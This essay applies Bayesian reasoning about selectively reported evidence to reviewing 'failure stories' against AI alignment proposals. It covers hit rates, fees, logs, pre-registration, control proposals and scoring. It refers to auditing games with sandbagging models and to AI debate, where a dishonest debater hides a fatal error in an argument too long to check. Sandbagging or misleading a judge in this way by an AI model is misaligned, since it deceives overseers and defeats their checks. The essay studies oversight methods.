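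That 2–3% is how often the models misbehaved, and it doesn't directly measure how reliable the audit is. With no planted flaw, nobody knows how many dangerous tendencies the audit missed. Someone also has to decide whether an overeager model counts as a hit or a false alarm. Planted flaws avoid this difficulty but may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a flaw that emerges in ordinary training could be more diffuse. Hit rates from auditing games may therefore overstate how often audits would find natural flaws.

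A failure story about a future system is even harder to score. Researchers can plant a flaw in a proposal, but to measure false alarms they also need proposals they know are sound. In the sandbagging game, the red team could vouch for the benign models because it had built them and checked their scores. Nobody can yet vouch for a method of training highly capable AI in the same way. Testing it on smaller models would help, but a breaker can reply that the failure appears only at larger scale.

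The false-alarm rate for such stories could easily be higher than in the games, because reviewers of a proposal that exists only on paper have no model to train. In the sandbagging game, the blue team cleared its one benign model only after training it and observing the effect on its scores.

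## Hidden searches, opposing arguers and rules for review

Reviewers will rarely have measured rates for the breaker who brings them a failure story, and they may not even know what kind of breaker they have hired. Suppose they think theirs is equally likely to be the selective breaker from the earlier examples or the prolific one, who finds stories about most sound proposals too. They also think the proposal is as likely to be flawed as sound. Out of 400 searches, 100 for each combination, they would expect this many stories:

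| Breaker | Flawed proposals | Sound proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 60 | 5 |
| Prolific | 95 | 80 |

Of these 240 stories, 155 are about flawed proposals, so a story should raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to 65%. But 175 of the 240 come from the prolific breaker, so the same story should raise the probability of a prolific breaker from 50% to 73%.

The breaker's work on other proposals then affects how much this story counts. If the breaker also delivers a story about an unrelated proposal, reviewers should be 88% sure that the breaker is prolific, and the probability that the first proposal is flawed falls from 65% to 59%. If the breaker searches the unrelated proposal and finds nothing, that probability rises to 80% instead. A builder therefore has good reason to ask which other proposals the breaker has delivered failure stories about.

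Real breakers don't come in two known types. Davis notes in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that people who receive evidence from others are generally uncertain how those people decide what to report. Reviewers can add more types to the table, but only types they have thought of.

### Dismissing a story because someone selected it

A builder who dislikes a failure story can always reply that a paid breaker went looking for it. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against using this reply as a "Fully General Counterargument", which would let people ignore any evidence they don't like.

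He distinguishes between listeners by how well they know the case. People who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject well enough to have taken a side, and have probably heard the best arguments for it. When an opponent leaves those arguments out, these listeners have no reason to infer that their side has further points they haven't heard. The opponent's facts still count against their side. Someone hearing about the subject for the first time, and from only one side, should be much more wary.

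In the coin example, a listener who has already seen all ten flips learns nothing from the speaker's choice of three, while one who has seen none has to infer the other seven. A builder is usually closer to knowing all the flips than an outside reviewer. But the builder hasn't seen the breaker's failed attempts either, and can fairly ask how many there were. A builder who wants to discount the story should say what likelihood ratio remains. For the prolific breaker it is about 1.2, which is small but still evidence against the proposal.

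### Arguments that an ideal reasoner would already know

Many failure stories contain no observations. The breaker who described the human simulator, for example, had not examined a trained network, and the story followed from facts about the training method that the builder already knew. But the calculations so far treat a failure story like a positive blood test, as an observation that reviewers could not have made by thinking.

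Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who is certain of some premises is also certain of everything that follows from them. Such a reasoner could learn from the breaker's choice to present a purely logical argument, but not from the argument's content. Real reviewers do learn from the content, because they hadn't worked out the consequences themselves, but the theory doesn't describe how.

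In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski argues that the difficulty runs deep. He imagines a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, and argues that the listener cannot meet all four of these conditions:

- The listener gives some probability to every rule by which a computer could generate the speaker's statements.
- The listener believes the speaker is honest, so that anything the speaker claims is true, though the speaker may choose what to claim.
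- The listener never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.
- A computer could calculate the listener's beliefs.

The proof uses a speaker who might be listing every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the speaker's statements keep fitting this pattern, the listener could become 60% confident that the speaker is following it. The listener would then think that any given theorem is at least 60% likely to be stated eventually. Since the speaker is honest, the listener must already give every theorem a probability of at least 60%, and every statement that the axioms refute a probability of at most 40%. A program that calculated the listener's beliefs could therefore tell provable statements from refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements, so no computer could calculate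 these beliefs.

The listener's problem is keeping beliefs about what the speaker will say consistent with beliefs about whether it is true. This is much harder than predicting the speaker. A program that lists theorems is simple, and the listener could predict each statement if the speaker went slowly enough.

Demski calls the result a theorem or conjecture and gives only an informal proof. He acknowledges that complete trust in the speaker is a strong assumption, although the argument can still work with some doubt. A listener who is 90% confident in the theorem-listing rule, and thinks each claim has a 90% chance of being true, would still have to give every theorem a probability of about 81%.

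The result covers beliefs about every statement of arithmetic, so it doesn't show that reviewers must go wrong about any particular failure story. They can treat the breaker's search like a calculation that nobody has done yet. Someone who doesn't know the millionth digit of pi can reasonably give a 10% probability to its being 7, even though the definition of pi determines the answer. Reviewers can likewise estimate how often a search ends in a story, which is what hit rates and false-alarm rates describe, without foreseeing the argument in it. These probabilities won't be perfectly consistent with everything else the reviewers believe, but Demski's argument suggests that nobody's could be.

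### When the builder answers back

Reviewers can also hear from the builder, who wants them to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose one speaker announces every head in the coin example and another announces every tail. After three heads and seven tails, a listener who adds up both reports gets the correct odds of 1 to 16 on a heads bias. The listener doesn't need to know how either speaker chose what to report.

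Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, one of the paper's conditions is that, whatever the truth is, someone who can reveal it wants it known. One party may be enough if the listener is sophisticated and knows what that party could have revealed, because the listener can then hold silence against that party. If the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough, although it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

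Competition can also make people search harder. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider an employer who can pay investigators only according to the final decision. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain why a single investigator would then have little reason to look for both sides of the case. An argument for a change and one against it cancel out, so finding both leads to the same decision, and the same pay, as finding nothing. Having two people each look for one side avoids this problem.

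Beniers and colleagues add that running the two searches one after the other can be cheaper. Suppose looking for a rebuttal to a failure story costs $1,000 in time and succeeds one time in four. Once the breaker has delivered a story, reviewers can offer $4,000 for a rebuttal that restores their earlier decision, which just covers the expected cost. If both sides search at once, reviewers have to promise in advance to pay each side when the decision stays the same, and someone could collect that money without searching. However, two searches in a row take longer.

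Opposed interests don't bring out facts that only one side knows. A builder would gladly report that the breaker's first 29 attempts failed, but only the breaker knows about them. And if realistic training would avoid the failure, the builder may have no way to show it. Yudkowsky also points out that courts assume a case has two sides, while many real questions have more. Neither the builder nor the breaker has much reason to look for a flaw that would defeat both the builder's proposal and the one the breaker prefers.

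### Arguments too long to check

A debater who knows that the other side is wrong may still be unable to show where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on tests of debate, a method in which two AI systems would argue for different answers while a person judges. They used human debaters and fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They report that they have no fix for this "obfuscated argument" problem.

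For example, suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. A judge with time to check five steps has a 5% chance of finding the error. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A builder faced with a long failure story could be in the honest debater's position, and so could a breaker faced with a long argument for safety.

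Breaking the argument into smaller parts doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation an AI can do quickly may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge, so the debaters can explore only one path through the parts. A dishonest debater can choose the parts so that an honest opponent can't tell which path leads to the error without solving an impossibly hard problem.

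In prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, one AI divides its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each, which is easier than having to find the false one. Its designers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, as long as the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Researchers disagree about how much the proof matters in practice. Some think it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, and would rather see experiments.

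Reviewers could use part of the idea without AI debaters. They could ask the builder and the breaker each to put a probability on every step of a failure story, then focus on the steps where their probabilities differ most. The builder would not have to refute the whole story at once, though this method would not catch an error that both had missed.

### What a fee does to a search

Reviewers can infer something about a breaker's hidden search from the size of the fee. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models an arguer who searches in private, pays for each attempt and shows only the successes. The arguer learns from failures and gives up when another attempt no longer seems worthwhile.

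In their numerical examples, an attempt succeeds seven times in eight if the arguer's side is right and once in eight if it is wrong. For a breaker, this means failure stories are easy to find for flawed proposals and hard to find for sound ones. The table shows what reviewers who start at 50% should believe once the breaker has delivered enough stories to earn the fee. The last row applies the same method to a larger fee.

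| Fee, in multiples of the cost of an attempt | Probability of a flaw if the fee requires one story | Probability of a flaw if it requires two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 97% |
| 6 | 81% | 95% |
| 8 | 50% | 88% |

With a fee of 4, a breaker who needs one story gives up after one failed attempt, so a story means that the first attempt worked. With a fee of 6, the breaker tries up to twice. With a fee of 8, the breaker never gives up, because even a story about a sound proposal takes only eight attempts on average. Every search then ends in a story, so reviewers learn nothing from the story.

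Requiring two stories restores much of the lost information. A breaker whose first attempt fails now expects a long, expensive search and stops. But with a fee of 6, the share of flawed proposals that the breaker fails to condemn rises from about 2% to 13%.

Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that the same evidence can be less persuasive when it comes from someone with more at stake. A small environmental group may need fewer arguments than a large company to persuade a regulator, because the regulator expects the company to have searched longer. If attempts took no money or effort, no amount of evidence could persuade, because the arguer would always search until there was enough. Attempts take AI breakers almost no money or effort, so reviewers who use them may need to pay lower fees or set a requirement that is harder to meet, such as a working demonstration.

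Reviewers could instead pay only for stories that pass an independent check. The check from an earlier example rejects nine in ten stories about sound proposals, so this breaker would need 80 attempts on average, instead of eight, to earn a fee for a sound proposal. The fee could then be nearly ten times as large before a story became worthless.

Requiring more stories doesn't help if the breaker already has plenty. Farina and colleagues conclude from their urn experiment that requiring senders to show a fixed number of items would be largely ineffective when the pool is large. Their senders had good items to choose from and paid nothing for them, while the arguer in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model pays for every new attempt. A second story is useful only if it was hard to get, so a reworded version of the first should not count.

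Paying breakers for their time rather than for stories removes their reason to stop at the first story that will pass, but reviewers then have to check that they did the work. Another option is to pay for a convincing case on either side. Felgenhauer and Schulte consider a journal editor who would publish a paper whichever answer it supported, as long as the evidence was strong enough. In that setting, a stronger incentive for the researcher to search is unambiguously good for the editor. For alignment proposals, though, making a convincing case for soundness is usually much harder than finding one failure story, so equal payments might still attract mostly failure stories.

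### Logs and registered plans

A complete log would give reviewers the attempt number and the full record of successes, which can entirely change a story's meaning, as earlier examples showed. But it is hard to know whether a log is complete.

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) studies a rule under which people who reveal one result must also reveal every earlier one. A professor who tells the dean that a journal accepted a paper would have to mention that a better journal had rejected it first. This rule would show reviewers how many failed attempts came before a story, but the breaker could still hide what came afterwards. If the breaker found a story on the third attempt and then failed 40 times, the search would look as if it had ended after three attempts. A log therefore needs to include every attempt from the first to a fixed end point.

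A known limit on the number of attempts solves this problem. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the sender runs a public experiment before any secret extra ones. If everyone knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by running that many and disclosing them all, even if they are uninformative. Similarly, if a breaker can work only on the reviewers' computers and has a budget of 50 runs, a log with 50 entries is complete.

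When the limit is unknown, suspicion can lead reviewers to misjudge an honest result. Suppose reviewers leave a proposal alone if the probability of a flaw is below one third, ask for changes if it is between one third and two thirds, and reject the proposal if it is higher. The breaker prefers rejection to changes, and changes to no action. After a public test, the reviewers put the probability of a flaw at 50%, so they should ask for changes. But the breaker could run a decisive second test in secret and report it only if it found a flaw. If reviewers think there is a 60% chance that the breaker did this, hearing nothing more should lower their estimate to 29%, and they will leave the proposal alone. This happens even if the breaker stopped after the public test, because the breaker has no way to prove it.

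The breaker will keep testing in secret only if they could gain from a further test. If reviewers could only accept or reject, and the public test had already led them to reject, the breaker would have no reason to continue. A scale of increasing rewards gives the breaker more reasons to run hidden tests than a single yes-or-no decision does.

Breakers could also register a search plan in advance. Schnakenberg, Montgomery and Little, in *Pre-registration and private experimentation*, find that this can help even if nobody enforces the plan. Without a plan, reviewers and breakers may settle into any of several patterns, including one where breakers make many hidden attempts and reviewers heavily discount their stories. When hidden searching is at its worst, breakers would also be better off in a pattern that limited it, because reviewers would give their stories more weight. Announcing a plan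 can help both sides settle on that pattern.

The result depends on a shared language for describing plans. A researcher planning a statistical analysis can name the variables and the test, but a breaker who promises ten attempts has to define an attempt and say whether a new version of a rejected story counts as another one. Without an agreed definition, the breaker could keep the promise and still search as long as before.

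### When a hidden search helps the reviewers

Compulsory logs can discourage useful tests. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a company that tests its own product and a regulator who decides whether the product stays on the market. Both would withdraw a product they knew was unsafe, but the regulator is more cautious than the company when they are unsure.

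A similar conflict could arise between reviewers and a builder who tests a proposal. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are sound. Reviewers keep a proposal if it has at least a 75% chance of being sound, while the builder would keep one with at least a 20% chance. A further test would prove 40 of the sound proposals sound and 5 of the flawed ones flawed. It would be inconclusive for the other 55, of which only 40, or 73%, would be sound.

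If the builder has to publish the results, reviewers will reject all 55 inconclusive cases, including 40 sound proposals. To avoid that loss, the builder doesn't run the test, and all 20 flawed proposals stay in use. If the builder can test in private, it loses nothing by doing so. It withdraws the 5 proposals that the test shows to be flawed and says nothing about the rest. Reviewers keep the remaining 95, of which 84% are sound. Both sides are better off than without the test.

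The advantage disappears if the builder and reviewers nearly agree. A builder who wanted at least a 70% chance of soundness would run the test even if publication were compulsory, and reviewers would do better with all the results. Herresthal likewise finds that hidden testing helps the regulator only when the conflict is large and the regulator initially leans towards keeping the product. The argument applies to builders who test their own work. It gives little support for letting paid breakers hide their attempts, because a breaker who earns money from failures has no reason to fear finding one.

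Hidden searching can also help listeners by making them suspicious. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the arguer can design each experiment and decide when to stop. In this model, private searches persuade less often than public ones but give the listener better information, and the listener's decisions improve as the arguer's stakes rise.

In Lou's example, a dean starts with a 20% belief that a professor's research is good, and will give a small raise at 40% or a big one at 80%. If the dean could see every test, the professor would choose one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass would happen half the time and bring the dean's belief to exactly 40%, enough for the small raise.

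If the professor can run more tests in secret, the dean has to consider that the professor may have run a second one that went badly. The professor then does best to choose a stricter test, which bad research passes only once in 16 times. The research passes just 25% of the time, but a pass raises the dean's belief that it is good to 80%. The chance that the dean rewards bad research falls from 30% to 5%.

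Sceptical reviewers might similarly push a breaker towards experiments that few sound proposals would fail. Felgenhauer and Schulte get the opposite result about stakes because their arguer can make more attempts but can't make any one attempt more reliable. A breaker with only a written proposal to work from is probably closer to that arguer, while one who can train and test models has more control over the quality of the evidence.

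### Control proposals and scored forecasts

Reviewers who can't observe the search can still test the breaker. In the example with two possible breakers, a story raised the probability of a flaw to 65%. Suppose the reviewers had first given the breaker a control, a proposal they knew was sound, without identifying it as one. A later story about the real proposal should then put the probability at 79% if the breaker had found nothing wrong with the control, but at only 55% if the breaker had delivered a story about it.

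A proposal with a planted flaw would be less useful here. Both breakers find most flaws, so one success would barely help distinguish them. A success would lower the probability of a flaw in the real proposal after a failure story from 65% to 62%, because the prolific breaker is more likely to succeed. After a search of the real proposal that found nothing, that probability would be about 27% if the breaker had found the planted flaw and 29% if not.

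Planted flaws are more useful when reviewers doubt that the breaker searched at all, because that doubt makes a report of no flaws much less reassuring. If the breaker found a hard-to-guess flaw planted in the same proposal, that would remove most of the doubt.

The breaker must not know which proposals are tests, and reviewers need controls they can trust. Until someone can vouch for a whole training method, reviewers could use narrower questions with known answers. For example, they could describe a method already tried on a small model, withhold the result, and ask the breaker for a story about how it failed. This would measure false alarms, but only about small models.

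Reviewers can also ask for a probability with each story and score it later. One common method is the Brier score, in which the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A breaker who thinks there is a 30% chance of failure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.57 for saying 90%. The expected penalty is lowest when breakers state the probability they believe.

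The penalty deters exaggeration only if it outweighs the fee the breaker could gain by exaggerating. If the penalty is $1,000 times the score, saying 90% costs this breaker an extra $360 on average, so they would still exaggerate if making the story seem more alarming could earn them $5,000. Reviewers could reduce this temptation by ignoring the forecast when deciding whether to accept the story.

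Scoring also needs an outcome, and a proposal for training future AI may not have one for years. Reviewers could instead score the breaker's forecasts of nearer events, such as whether the builder will find an inconsistency within a month or whether a planned experiment will show the predicted behaviour. A good record on these would show that the breaker can judge some failure stories well, but it would be weaker evidence about their judgement of failures that appear only in much more capable systems.
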